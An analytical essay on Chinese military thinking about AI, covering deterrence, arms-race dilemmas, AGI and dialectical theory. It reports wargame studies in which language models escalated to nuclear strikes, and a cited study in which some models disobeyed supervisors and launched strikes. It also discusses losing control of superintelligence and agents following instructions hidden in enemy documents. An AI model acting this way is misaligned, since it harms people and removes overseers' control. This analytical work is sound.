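Jia and Wang argue that a neural network learns to sort data into classes by transforming them mathematically, so it finds correlations but doesn't understand causes. Better algorithms, more data and faster hardware improve the sorting but don't change its nature. AI therefore does well at tasks with clear boundaries, explicit rules and results that are easy to score, such as board games, image recognition and translation. They conclude that the AI of their day could not develop directly into AGI.

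Jia and Wang also accuse other scholars of generalizing from a few spectacular cases. They criticize, for example, a 2016 newspaper article in which Yuan Yi inferred from AlphaGo's victory that computers could imitate human intuition and inspiration, and that AI might therefore push informatized war towards intelligentized war. Jia and Wang prefer to trace how AI changes a fighting force's units, the structure that connects them, and the process of combat.

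### Units, structure and process

AI helps a unit (a soldier, vehicle or aircraft that carries out a task) make better sense of signals, because battlefield sensors already produce digital data and tactical tasks usually have clear rules. In an American exercise in October 2017, sonar buoys sent signals to an MQ-9 drone, which relayed them to a ground station. An algorithm there worked out a search pattern for submarines, and the station sent it to the drone.

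AI also makes units easier to replace. Jia and Wang estimate that training a competent American fighter pilot takes about five years and costs $3 million to $11 million, so a war lasting a few months would end before replacements were ready. Engineers train a piloting program once and then copy it. One such program, ALPHA, beat experienced pilots in simulated combat in 2016 and could run on a $35 computer. The savings are limited, though, because an unmanned fighter still needs an engine, sensors and weapons.

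Cheap, capable units make it possible to build a force with no centre. Mechanized armies were organized like trees, with orders branching out from a headquarters. Informatized forces are networks, but they depend on a few key nodes, such as command centres, radar aircraft, air bases and aircraft carriers. If an enemy destroys enough of these, the rest can no longer fight as a system. A drone swarm has no such nodes, so drones with the same functions can take over from those that are lost.

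Jia and Wang argue that this change applies only to battles and campaigns. A great power would still need airfields and carriers to cover long distances. It would also need large ground radars, because small drones cannot supply enough power or carry a big enough antenna. The armed forces as a whole would therefore still have vulnerable nodes.

A modern fighter's sensors can assemble a picture of the battle faster than its pilot can respond, which makes the human decision the slowest step in the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Jia and Wang think AI could take part in that decision or even lead it, and that a side with a much faster loop could cause its enemy's whole system to collapse. Their view of tactical speed is close to that of Chen Hanghui, who predicted the battlefield singularity.

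### Why they call AI an enabler

Jia and Wang call AI an "enabler" (赋能器) of informatized warfare and describe the result as informatization plus specialized intelligence. They borrow a test from the economist Brian Arthur, who uses the term "redomaining" for achieving an existing purpose with a different family of technologies, which also opens up new possibilities. The move from industrial machinery to computers meets this test, but they think AI does not, because it is a branch of information technology and relies on the sensors, networks and weapons that informatized forces already have.

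The sceptics also see limits to AI's use in strategy. AI can help leaders sift intelligence, but a dispute between great powers may not work like a game with clear rules, and some of the important factors may not exist as data. A program that finds correlations is poorly suited to deciding whether to go to war.

This dispute is partly about words. A force with cheap swarms, no central node at the front and machines leading tactical decisions would seem revolutionary to the soldiers fighting against it, however its technology was classified. But the classification has practical consequences. An army with poor data links should fix them before buying swarms if AI depends on informatization, but it might hope to skip that work if intelligentized war is a separate stage.

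### Deterrence with conventional weapons

Jia and Wang believe that China and the United States already deter each other without nuclear weapons, because each can destroy the other's key nodes in the western Pacific. A war would quickly disable both sides' military systems, with losses neither government could accept. AI makes strikes on these nodes more effective but does little to protect the nodes. Each side therefore has more to fear from a war, which makes the balance more stable.

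This argument has a serious weakness, because the same strikes can destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. Suppose each side has ten nodes, a full-strength attack destroys five of the enemy's, and striking power falls in proportion to the nodes lost. The side that strikes first destroys five nodes and loses two or three to the weakened reply. If AI lets a full-strength attack destroy nine nodes, the victim has one left and can destroy only about one in return, so better weapons increase the victim's losses but reduce the attacker's.

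In a footnote, Jia and Wang dismiss as outdated the theory that the balance between attack and defence affects the chance of war. Yet they define nuclear stability by whether both sides could retaliate after being attacked. Conventional forces that depend on exposed nodes do badly by that standard. Jia and Wang suggest that future swarms might survive a first attack and strike back on their own, including at civilian infrastructure. They present this as a distant possibility and acknowledge that it raises ethical and escalation problems.

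### Why nuclear deterrence would survive

The sceptics' nuclear argument is stronger because it rests on physical limits. AI can only interpret signals that sensors receive, so it cannot find a missile that radar and infrared sensors miss. Drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy hardened silos, and they would struggle to find every mobile launcher hidden in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country. A limited number of underwater drones could not track every missile submarine. AI may help missile defences tell warheads from decoys, but it doesn't make interceptors cheap or reliable.

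An attacker needs to destroy nearly all of a country's mobile launchers, which is very hard even with excellent software. If the country has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, ten will survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about one in 38,000. If the chance for each launcher is 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 100 rises to 37 per cent. The danger would therefore come from near-perfect detection, or from a single flaw that exposed many launchers at once.

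Jia and Wang go too far when they conclude that AI hardly affects nuclear decisions. They reason that a country whose weapons can survive an attack does not need to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles land, so its leaders need not hurry. But the US Department of Defense has reported for several years that China is developing a launch-on-warning posture, which would make the speed and accuracy of warning software very important. A government may also act on a mistaken fear that its weapons are vulnerable. Jia and Wang themselves warn that an underwater drone hunting attack submarines could be mistaken for one hunting submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

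### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Other Chinese doubts concern the consequences of using AI. On 7 May 2020, *PLA Daily* printed an article by Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei on the risks of military AI. They ask why countries would field systems that are not yet robust or predictable, and answer that no great power dares to fall behind. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

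They give no numbers, but hypothetical scores can show the logic. Two countries each choose whether to test a new AI system thoroughly or field it early. The first score in each pair is country A's, the second is country B's, and higher is better.

| | B tests thoroughly | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests thoroughly** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A fields early** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A scores 4 by fielding early and 3 by testing. If B fields early, A scores 1 by also fielding early and 0 by testing. Fielding early is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both field early and score 1 when they could have scored 3 by testing. An agreement could help if breaking it carried an expected penalty of more than one point, but inspectors would have to be able to detect violations. Xu and Yang note that AI is hard to track because it is more software than hardware and civilian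 firms keep developing it.

Systems that countries rush into service may fail when conditions change quickly. Enemies will also try to break in and corrupt their training data. If an army trains its software on recordings of enemy radar, for instance, the enemy can broadcast misleading signals in peacetime and change them when war begins.

Xu and Yang's warning about striking first concerns a different problem, which can arise in a crisis even when both sides prefer peace. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, attacking a side that waits is worth 2, a simultaneous attack is worth 1 and being caught waiting is worth 0. Waiting is then the better choice for a government that thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to wait too. If faster targeting lowers the value of being caught waiting to minus 2, that threshold rises to 75 per cent. Each side then needs more trust to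 hold back and has less time to establish it, even though neither has become more aggressive.

The two 2020 articles disagree mainly about whether better weapons would discourage attacks. Jia and Wang expect stronger weapons to deter them, while Xu and Yang expect faster weapons to tempt states to strike first. The outcome depends largely on whether the side that is hit first can still retaliate, so Jia and Wang's optimism is better founded for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones.

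### Fog, prediction and "cool thinking"

Liu Shucai argued in 2018 that AI changes the fog of war but does not remove it. A commander who once had no report on a valley might now have one that rates it 90 per cent likely to be empty, but would then have to wonder whether the software was trained on such terrain and whether the enemy has made the valley look empty. The *PLA Daily* article of November 2026 on uncertainty in command takes much the same view, so this doubt has persisted through several generations of AI.

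Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang, writing on the same newspaper page as Xu and Yang, raise a similar doubt about computer wargames. They argue that combat involves so much chance that even an accurate model, run many times, may give results far from what happens. If a landing succeeds in 60 of 100 simulated runs, the real one may still fail, even if the model is sound. Hu and Wang would use simulations to discover what makes a plan fail, with people making the command decisions in the game. They think wargames became less useful as computers took them over, and they name the games before Pearl Harbor and Midway among the famous successes. Midway is an awkward example, because it shows that people can distort a wargame too. The Japanese umpire overruled hits on his own side's carriers, and Japan then lost four carriers in the real battle.

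In 2017, Li Renbo and Huang Jin called for "cool thinking" and for choosing uses of AI by operational need. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed barriers to military AI. Twenty came from the PLA or its academies and 16 from the defence industry. The writers worried about keeping communications working in intense combat, poor military data, weak sensors and inadequate testing. Many feared that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on friendly troops.

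Most of these specialists did not doubt AI's potential. Bresnick found that many had exuberant hopes for it and saw a chance to catch up with the United States. Zhang Xicheng's 2026 complaint about "technological ornaments" is also compatible with optimism about AI. Such authors can agree with the boldest predictions about 2040 and still oppose buying a particular system now.

### What still holds in 2026

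Jia and Wang's description of AI is the most outdated part of their argument. General-purpose models now write and test software, draft plans and work for hours as agents, choosing their own steps towards a goal. Nobody has to reduce these tasks to explicit rules first. The models still learn from statistical patterns, but that turned out to be a poor guide to how many kinds of work they could do. To their credit, Jia and Wang limited their conclusions to existing technology and warned that AI might advance in a sudden leap.

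The sceptics' claim about strategy still holds in a narrower form. A language model can argue for and against a blockade without being given fixed rules, so AI can now attempt such questions. But it is still hard to tell whether the advice is good, because no one can rerun a crisis over Taiwan to find out which recommendation would have kept the peace.

The case for calling AI a mere enabler has also weakened. Software that recognizes a radar signal improves an existing informatized force. Agents that write the force's software, plan its supplies and redesign its tactics might come closer to meeting Arthur's test, because they would do work that armies have always organized around human staffs. If Iida is right that the dispute depends on forecasts of progress, the speed of progress since 2020 favours the writers who expected a military revolution.

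The sceptics' physical arguments are almost as strong as they were. A better model doesn't shorten the distance across the Pacific, strengthen a drone's radar or let conventional explosives break open a silo. It could help engineers design better sensors and weapons, but armies would still have to build them in large numbers, which takes years.

Poisoned data remains a danger, and agents are exposed to a new form of it. An agent that reads captured documents may follow instructions the enemy has hidden in them. If it can also send orders or change other software, the mistake can have much wider effects than a mislabelled photograph. More capable AI also increases the advantage of fielding it before a rival does, so Xu and Yang's prisoner's dilemma is harder to escape now than when they described it.

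## General and superhuman AI in Chinese military writing

Jia and Wang limited their case against a military revolution to the AI of 2020. In "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng asked what would happen to war if machines became as capable as people. The article, which *PLA Daily* printed on its Military Forum page on 21 January 2025, is the most direct treatment of AGI in the PLA's press.

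Both authors belong to the College of Joint Operations at the National Defense University. Hu is a professor and engineer who held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Xi Jinping signed the order for his military merit citation, and by 2020 Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform. He has spent much of his career simulating war on computers, so his doubts about what computers can do in war are worth taking seriously.

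Much of the article consists of questions, and the authors leave several of them open.

### More than an enabling technology

Rong and Hu begin with a view close to Jia and Wang's, that AI is only an enabling technology (赋能). They support it with a good comparison to cyberweapons, for which many countries once had high hopes that now look somewhat exaggerated.

They reply that AGI is different because it would react faster and know more than any person, and would make swarms of autonomous weapons strong in attack and hard to defend against. More importantly, they write, it would speed up science and technology. AGI would therefore affect how often an army gets better weapons, such as missiles, as well as how it fights individual battles.

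The size of this effect depends on how much of the work is research. Suppose a new radar jammer takes three years to design and two to test and manufacture. If AGI cut the design time to three months, a new generation could arrive every 2.25 years instead of every five. In nine years, the army would field four generations, while an enemy without AGI would field one. Design would be twelve times faster, but the whole process would be only 2.2 times faster because testing and manufacturing would still take two years. The gain would be greater for software, which doesn't have to be manufactured.

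Rong and Hu also argue, less convincingly, that "enabling" hardly covers all of AI's present military uses, which range from intelligence analysis to logistics. But one would expect an enabling technology to have many uses. Electricity enabled thousands of existing tasks and was still revolutionary, so AI could be both enabling and revolutionary. Many Chinese military authors seem to see no conflict between the two. *PLA Daily*'s *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), an article on how AI enables operations, also credits AI with profoundly changing the form of war.

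*Military Rules before Algorithms* (2026), from the same newspaper, makes a better objection. It argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only when armies also changed their organization, tactics and command. An army that needs five years to retrain its units would gain little from a new jammer every two years.

### Would AGI put an end to war?

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength or will. Rong and Hu report that some scholars expect AGI to make war rare or abolish it by preventing such misjudgments.

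A bargaining example shows why this is plausible. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 points, and war damage would take 10 points from each. If both know that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, A expects 50 points from fighting and B expects 30. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. But suppose A thinks its chance is 80 per cent, while B thinks A's chance is only 50 per cent. A will then accept no less than 70 points and B no less than 40, a total of 110 points, which is more than the territory is worth. An AGI that convinced both governments of the true odds would make a settlement possible again.

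Rong and Hu do not expect AGI to end war. They write that it could remove much miscalculation, but that some uncertainty is part of war and some wars have other causes. AGI would also add new uncertainty, an "artificial intelligence fog", because it is opaque and nobody has experience of using it. A general might know where every enemy tank is but not what the enemy's AGI will do with them. Good intelligence could also make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles.

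Their most important objection is that AGI favours the attacker, which makes striking first the best defence. Better information would then not be enough to secure peace. In the same example, suppose whichever side attacks first wins 80 per cent of the time. Each government then expects 70 points from attacking first, and no division of 100 points can give both that much, even though neither is mistaken about anything. With the other figures unchanged, no division can satisfy both governments once the first attacker's chance of winning passes 60 per cent.

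Rong and Hu give little support for their claim that AGI favours attack, mentioning only the speed and numbers of autonomous weapons. AGI could also design cheaper interceptors and better decoys, or fix flaws in an army's software before an enemy found them. If AGI helped defenders more than attackers, then by the same reasoning war would become less likely.

The Chinese academics Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao also fear a first strike. Their paper *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (2025) argues that American military AI could provoke pre-emptive nuclear strikes and an arms race, whereas Rong and Hu attribute the danger to the technology, whoever owns it. Ding and Jiang want China to seek international rules and cooperation with Washington, but also to strengthen its own intelligentized forces, which by their own reasoning could add to the race.

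Jingdong Yuan's survey of Chinese views, *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026), reports more specific fears. Some analysts think AI could find and track nuclear weapons well enough to weaken a country's ability to retaliate. Others worry that neither side could predict what the other's opaque systems would do in a crisis. The first fear contradicts Jia and Wang's confidence that hidden missiles would stay hidden.

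Rong and Hu also expect AGI to spread more easily than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, because armies can readily add it to what they already have. Countries that are behind would then probably field immature systems. Building an AGI might take computing power that few states have, but running a copy would take much less, so the prediction depends on whether the builders can keep their models from leaking.

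### Would AGI be the ultimate deterrent?

Rong and Hu define deterrence as keeping a capability frightening enough to stop an adversary from acting. Deterrence becomes "ultimate" when the capability is too powerful to use, as with nuclear weapons that would destroy both sides. They think AGI might be similarly frightening because it is fast and decisive, has no empathy and would leave an opponent very little room to manoeuvre.

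One difficulty they raise is that governments could not measure AGI accurately and might overestimate an enemy's. A nuclear test shows everyone what a bomb can do, but an army that demonstrated how its AGI wins battles would help the enemy prepare for it.

Another difficulty is who would have the authority to fire. Rong and Hu write that the deterrent effect shrinks greatly if people keep that authority, but if AGI has it, machines with no stake in human life decide who dies. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) supports the first point by citing Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, who found that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. But a threat nobody can withdraw remains in force after a false alarm.

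The nuclear comparison also fails for a reason that Rong and Hu do not mention. Any use of a nuclear weapon crosses an obvious line, but an army would use AGI every day to schedule trucks and read intercepted messages, so there would be no comparable line for an enemy to fear crossing. Although AGI might make an army's other threats more effective, it would not deter in the same way as nuclear weapons. Rong and Hu conclude only that "human nature" ultimately decides outcomes.

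### Language models in nuclear wargames

Rong and Hu warn against giving machines the authority to fire, citing a wargame in which large models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" from a neutral posture. The researchers who ran the wargame worked at Georgia Tech, Stanford and Northeastern, but Rong and Hu attribute it to Cornell University, which hosts the preprint server where the study first appeared.

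In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created eight imaginary countries and had one language model play all of them. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiations to a nuclear strike. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten runs of each combination.

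All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. Each action had a score, from minus 2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear strike. In runs with a neutral start, the average daily total for a country played by GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26.

Nuclear use varied much more between models. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in any scenario. In the neutral scenario, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. GPT-4-Base's explanation for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." Rong and Hu's description is therefore true of three of the five models, and mostly of GPT-4-Base, which was not representative of commercial products. The neutral scenario was also less peaceful than its name suggests, because the researchers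 had given some countries the aim of changing the world order.

A year later, Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. But the countries still escalated somewhat. The researchers also did not measure whether the countries achieved their national goals, so a commander who cared about winning might not want to give the model the same instructions.

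Payne's February 2026 experiment put newer models under more pressure. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated its already extreme choices.

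GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole increase. None of the models ever made a concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions or forms of surrender.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look far more reassuring. The study collected about 380,000 answers from eight American and Chinese models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In the crisis questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Two Chinese models, GLM and ERNIE, chose nuclear options most and least often respectively.

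The two studies' results differ partly because Payne counted games, which contain many decisions, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Gemini recommended nuclear use in 1.9 per cent of answers to the benchmark's crisis questions. If it had the same chance of using a nuclear weapon on each of 21 independent turns, it would use one in about a third of crises. Real decisions in a crisis are not independent, but a small risk on each turn can still become a large risk over a long confrontation.

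The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, all five answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases. DeepSeek's answers matched in 25 per cent, and on 42 per cent of the questions it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

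None of these systems controlled real weapons, and none of the studies compared its models with people playing the same game. The studies' relevance to the PLA is also uncertain because Payne's prompts and those of Jensen and colleagues were in English. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese, so using Chinese might also change the answers.

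The later studies support Rong and Hu's caution about handing over the authority to fire. They also cast doubt on AGI as the ultimate deterrent, because threats in Payne's games provoked further escalation more often than they made the opponent comply.

### Controlling something cleverer than people

Rong and Hu cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said he had never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent. They add that some researchers think people may be unable to supervise a superintelligence, and ask whether "we" could really control a powerful AGI. They question whether commanders could still make the final decisions, as *PLA Daily* had said they should three weeks earlier.

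Suppose a superintelligence proposes a plan for 300 ships and 2,000 drones, and no officer fully understands the plan. The military loses most of the system's benefit if the commander rejects every such plan, but human approval becomes a formality if the commander accepts them.

People sometimes control those who know more than they do. The Party's leaders command Hu Xiaofeng, who knows more about computer wargames than they do. But the Party can dismiss an expert or ask another one, and experts need salaries and fear punishment. A superintelligence might share none of these weaknesses, and there might be no independent expert able to check its work. Checking a plan can be easier than inventing it, as with an interceptor's flight path, but it is much harder when the plan depends on guessing how a foreign government will react.

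AI systems may disobey orders before they surpass human intelligence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 language models in simulations. Some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not solve the problem. Among PLA authors, Liu Xiaoguang came closest to this concern when he warned in 2023 that self-evolving weapons might escape human control.

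Rong and Hu conclude that AI must stay under human control and that people must "align" it with human values. One of their reasons is that people might misuse AI in a moment of passion, but that is also a reason to doubt human control. Another is that AI will always have biases because humans train it. Both may be good reasons to want oversight, but neither resolves Hinton's doubt that it would work.

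### Would a war without bloodshed still be war?

Rong and Hu ask whether a war fought entirely by autonomous machines would still be "violent and bloody warfare". A weaker side might never get a chance to act. They also raise, only as a question, the possibility that two governments might settle a war by simulation before it began. That idea is striking coming from Hu, who built the PLA's wargaming system.

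It would be very hard. Both governments would have to trust the same simulation, and the one that lost would have a strong reason to dispute the simulation's assumptions. To get an accurate result, each side would also have to enter its secrets, such as where its submarines are and which enemy codes it can read. Revealing them would destroy some of the advantage that the simulation was supposed to measure.

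Rong and Hu also suggest that AGI could use language to make war bloodless. They borrow from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues that stories shape human behaviour and that machines can now invent them. AGI could form intimate relationships with people, fake evidence from the battlefield and shape public opinion before a conflict. In Harari's view, it could persuade people to pull the trigger, so it would not need killer robots. Rong and Hu wonder whether people might come to worship AGI as a "deity".

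Some of this manipulation needs no AGI, and they acknowledge that early signs of it have already appeared in recent conflicts. It is less clear whether it could replace fighting altogether. A false video might make a garrison surrender, but its government could learn the truth the next day and send another garrison.

They conclude that war may change in form but not in essence. Even a bloodless war would force an enemy to submit to another's will and would cause substantial "collateral damage". They say the essence of war lies in "human nature", which they define as the product of culture, history, behaviour and values, and they think AI could hardly reproduce it.

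This conclusion keeps the essence of war constant partly by redefining war. The editor's note above the article names violence and coercion as war's permanent features. Rong and Hu keep coercion but allow that war might not be bloody, and they never settle whether it still requires force. If coercion alone is enough, a trade embargo or a blackmail campaign could count as war. But if war also requires violence, AGI might change war's nature after all, by letting states coerce each other without violence.

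### Would AGI overturn the theory of war?

Large models are trained on so much human writing that they can connect fields that few scholars master together. Rong and Hu write that people who gave these models classic works of philosophy, history and economics found that the models could compare all the scholarly positions and produce views of their own, "not without originality". AGI might therefore reinterpret the classics of war and help rebuild military theory.

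Rong and Hu accept that this could improve the theory but doubt that it could overturn it. They write that the science of war is practical as well as theoretical, and that AGI is fundamentally incapable of the practical part. This is the least convincing claim in the article. They have just said that AGI could design weapons and perhaps escape human control, and a machine that could do those things would surely learn something from practice. It could study the results of each attack and adjust the next one. Most PLA officers have never fought a war either, so they too depend on books, exercises and other countries' experience.

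Two *PLA Daily* articles from November 2026 are more optimistic. Zhang and Meng expect a database of past wars and exercises to turn commanders' experience into a shared resource, so that the art of command no longer depends on flashes of insight from a few military geniuses. Li Shuwu (2026) discusses how intelligent technology can help to apply military theory, and argues that the technology is more than a tool because it can reshape how people understand war. Li proposes using simulations to explore future forms of combat and breaking abstract theories into modules that units can combine and test.

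Neither article's proposal requires a machine as intelligent as a person. Li leaves the theorists in charge and gives them better tools, which is compatible with Rong and Hu's doubts about replacing them. Zhang and Meng go further, since they think software could store and pass on some of the practical judgment that Rong and Hu reserve for people. But a database records mostly what commanders did, and much less of what they noticed and decided to ignore.

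### The surprise strike and the missing sequel

Rong and Hu end by urging the PLA to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously. They say its two priorities for the coming period should be learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against a surprise strike (突袭) by an adversary that has it.

Rong and Hu do not describe such a strike. An AGI might plan and coordinate an attack faster than the defenders could react, or the attacker might use a weapon that an AGI had invented in secret. The second would be harder to prepare for, because satellites can detect an invasion fleet assembling, but a breakthrough in a data centre might give no outward sign until the attack. Their warning resembles Western arguments that the first state with AGI could gain a decisive advantage, though they do not say how long such a lead would last.

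The column's editor, Ye Chaoyang, takes a calmer view in a short afterword. Ye cites the futurist Roy Amara's observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. He adds that AI researchers who think they have finished 90 per cent of the journey may look back and find they have barely passed 10 per cent. He also writes of the "enabling applications" of intelligent technologies, using vocabulary that Rong and Hu had rejected.

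PLA authors did not publicly develop the article's ideas about deterrence, loss of control or an AGI surprise strike. In 2025 and 2026 they wrote mostly about using available AI. Deng Xiaolin and two co-authors, for example, asked in the magazine *Military Digest* in early 2026 how generative AI would "empower" future war. According to Yuan's summary, they treat it as support for command decisions and for understanding a changing battlefield. Zhang Xicheng, writing in November 2026, calls preparation for intelligentized war a question that the PLA must answer before its rivals do. He singles out unmanned combat, intelligent sensing and quantum information as technologies, and does not mention AGI.

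The release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, may explain part of the change. It came out the day before *PLA Daily* printed Rong and Hu's article, and officers who wanted to write about AI soon had a capable domestic system to discuss. Yuan reports that the PLA's projects now include robot dogs that run on DeepSeek's models. Political caution may also have contributed, because an AI that nobody can control is an awkward subject in an army that puts obedience to the Party first. The discussion may also have continued in classified work, where Hu's experience with wargames would be most useful.

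## What Marxist dialectics and classical strategy contribute

PLA authors often support their predictions about AI with much older ideas. Some come from dialectical materialism, which Chinese officers learn as part of their political education. In this philosophy of Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, material conditions drive history and change comes from conflict between opposing forces. Other ideas come from Sun Tzu's *The Art of War*, which is more than two thousand years old. Kania thinks this heritage might help Chinese theorists notice a revolution in warfare before Americans do.

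### From quantity to quality

Engels argued that small changes in amount can add up to a change in kind, as when water warms degree by degree and then boils. He took an example from Napoleon. The Mamelukes, Egypt's cavalry, were better individual fighters than the French, so two of them could beat three Frenchmen. But 1,000 Frenchmen could beat 1,500 Mamelukes, because French discipline mattered more in larger groups.

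PLA authors apply this idea to drone swarms. In *PLA Daily* in 2021, Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong described swarms as a growth in numbers that brings a change in quality. Yang Yaohui had explained in the same newspaper in June 2019 how this might work. Fish stay in a shoal without a leader by swimming the way their neighbours swim, avoiding collisions and keeping up. Yang Yaohui thought a network could likewise turn simple machines into an intelligent force. He expected each machine to have little intelligence because, by his figures, computers could simulate only 25,000 human brain cells, while an adult has 100 billion. Counting brain cells was a poor way to judge software, and today's far more capable models weaken this reason for relying on large numbers of machines.

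The same idea underlies the PLA's account of how one form of war (战争形态) replaces another. In an article on "war design", printed beside Yang's, Wang Ke, Bai Guangwei and Yuan Yi proposed that a new form of war exists once the technology of the main weapons, the organization of forces and the way armies fight have all changed, in that order. They treat a qualitative change in the weapons as decisive and the other two changes as following from it.

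The tank shows how the test works. British tanks first fought in 1916, Germany formed its first armoured divisions in 1935, and those divisions overran France in 1940. By this test, the new form of war arrived 24 years after the new weapon. France also had good tanks in 1940 but had spread many of them among its infantry, which supports using a test that covers more than the weapon. However, the French could not be sure that all three changes had happened until after they had lost.

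Wang and his co-authors concluded in 2019 that war was moving into an advanced stage of informatized warfare, with increasingly obvious intelligent features. Since then, drones have become a main weapon in Ukraine, which made its unmanned forces a separate branch in 2024. But people still pilot most of the drones, and infantry still hold the ground. The test can't show whether this is a new form of war, because it has no threshold for how much change counts as a change of quality. Jia and Wang used a similar trio (units, structure and process) and saw only improved informatized warfare.

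Theorists of war have no equivalent of water's boiling point for predicting when warfare will change in kind, but some give dates anyway. According to Puranen and Kukkola, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng expect the first phase of intelligentized warfare to peak by 2030 and a more autonomous phase to emerge around the 2050s. In a final phase, which they do not date, AGI would command whole formations. This timetable can't be derived from dialectics, though Hu and Sun may have good technical reasons for it.

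### Spear and shield

The Chinese word for "contradiction", 矛盾, joins the characters for spear and shield. It comes from an ancient story about a merchant who boasted that his spear could pierce anything and his shield could stop anything. Mao called the unity of opposites the basic law of dialectics. Under this law, two opposing things depend on each other and shape each other's development, so nobody can understand one without the other.

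Yang and Gao apply dialectics in a straightforward way when they compare drones and anti-drone defences to a spear and shield. If defenders jam drones, attackers build drones that need no radio link. Defenders then deploy decoys to fool the software, and attackers add sensors that can recognize decoys. An army that expects this cycle will start developing a defence against its own new weapon before the enemy copies the weapon.

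The advice is sound, but it doesn't help determine which side is ahead at a given moment or how long its lead will last. In *Offensive and defensive operations and future trends of intelligent warfare*, Tong Shouwei and Huang Shuhai (2024), of the Southwest Technology and Engineering Research Institute, took a dialectical view of attack and defence. They looked for the "balance point" of intelligent warfare and concluded that China should build up its intelligent forces and its systems for attack and defence faster. They could easily have reached this conclusion without dialectics.

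### Technology or people

Engels also argued that new weapons force armies to fight differently, often against their commanders' wishes. He wrote that in the Franco-Prussian War, Prussian soldiers under rifle fire broke from columns into loose lines over their officers' opposition. Puranen and Kukkola note that *The Science of Military Strategy* paraphrases Engels when it describes warfare as evolving "as a reflection of material reality". The PLA has a shorter saying, "technology determines tactics" (技术决定战术). Chen Hanghui's battlefield singularity follows the same logic, because in it machine speed determines the commander's role.

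This is hard to reconcile with Mao's doctrine that people decide wars. One solution is to apply them at different levels. Blasko (2010), in *Does Doctrine Drive Technology or Does Technology Drive Doctrine?*, explained that the PLA's concept of People's War puts strategy above technology. In *‘Technology Determines Tactics’* (2011), he found that the PLA fits its tactics and doctrine, but not necessarily its strategy, to the weapons it has. For example, a poorly armed force might accept that it can't win a tank battle and choose a long guerrilla war instead.

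Deng Sijia offered another solution in *PLA Daily* (2020). Deng wrote that technology determines tactics only by supplying their material basis, and that new equipment does not produce new tactics by itself. People have to work out what it can do, or they may use a carbine as a club. Deng's phrase for this work, 主观见诸于客观 (roughly, "putting subjective ideas into objective practice"), comes almost word for word from Mao's 1938 lectures. The French tanks of 1940 are a good example of Deng's point.

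AI makes both solutions harder to maintain. Deng expects intelligent "combat laboratories" to generate operational plans on their own and lead to new concepts and tactics. Machines would then do some of the inventive work that Deng reserves for people a few paragraphs earlier. Dividing the two ideas by level also becomes harder once AI can advise on strategy.

A third approach separates the changing form of war from its permanent essence. A 2023 article in *PLA Daily* argued that the methods of People's War change with the times but its essence does not, and that people remain the main factor. No evidence could disprove this view or the broader doctrine that people decide the outcome of wars.

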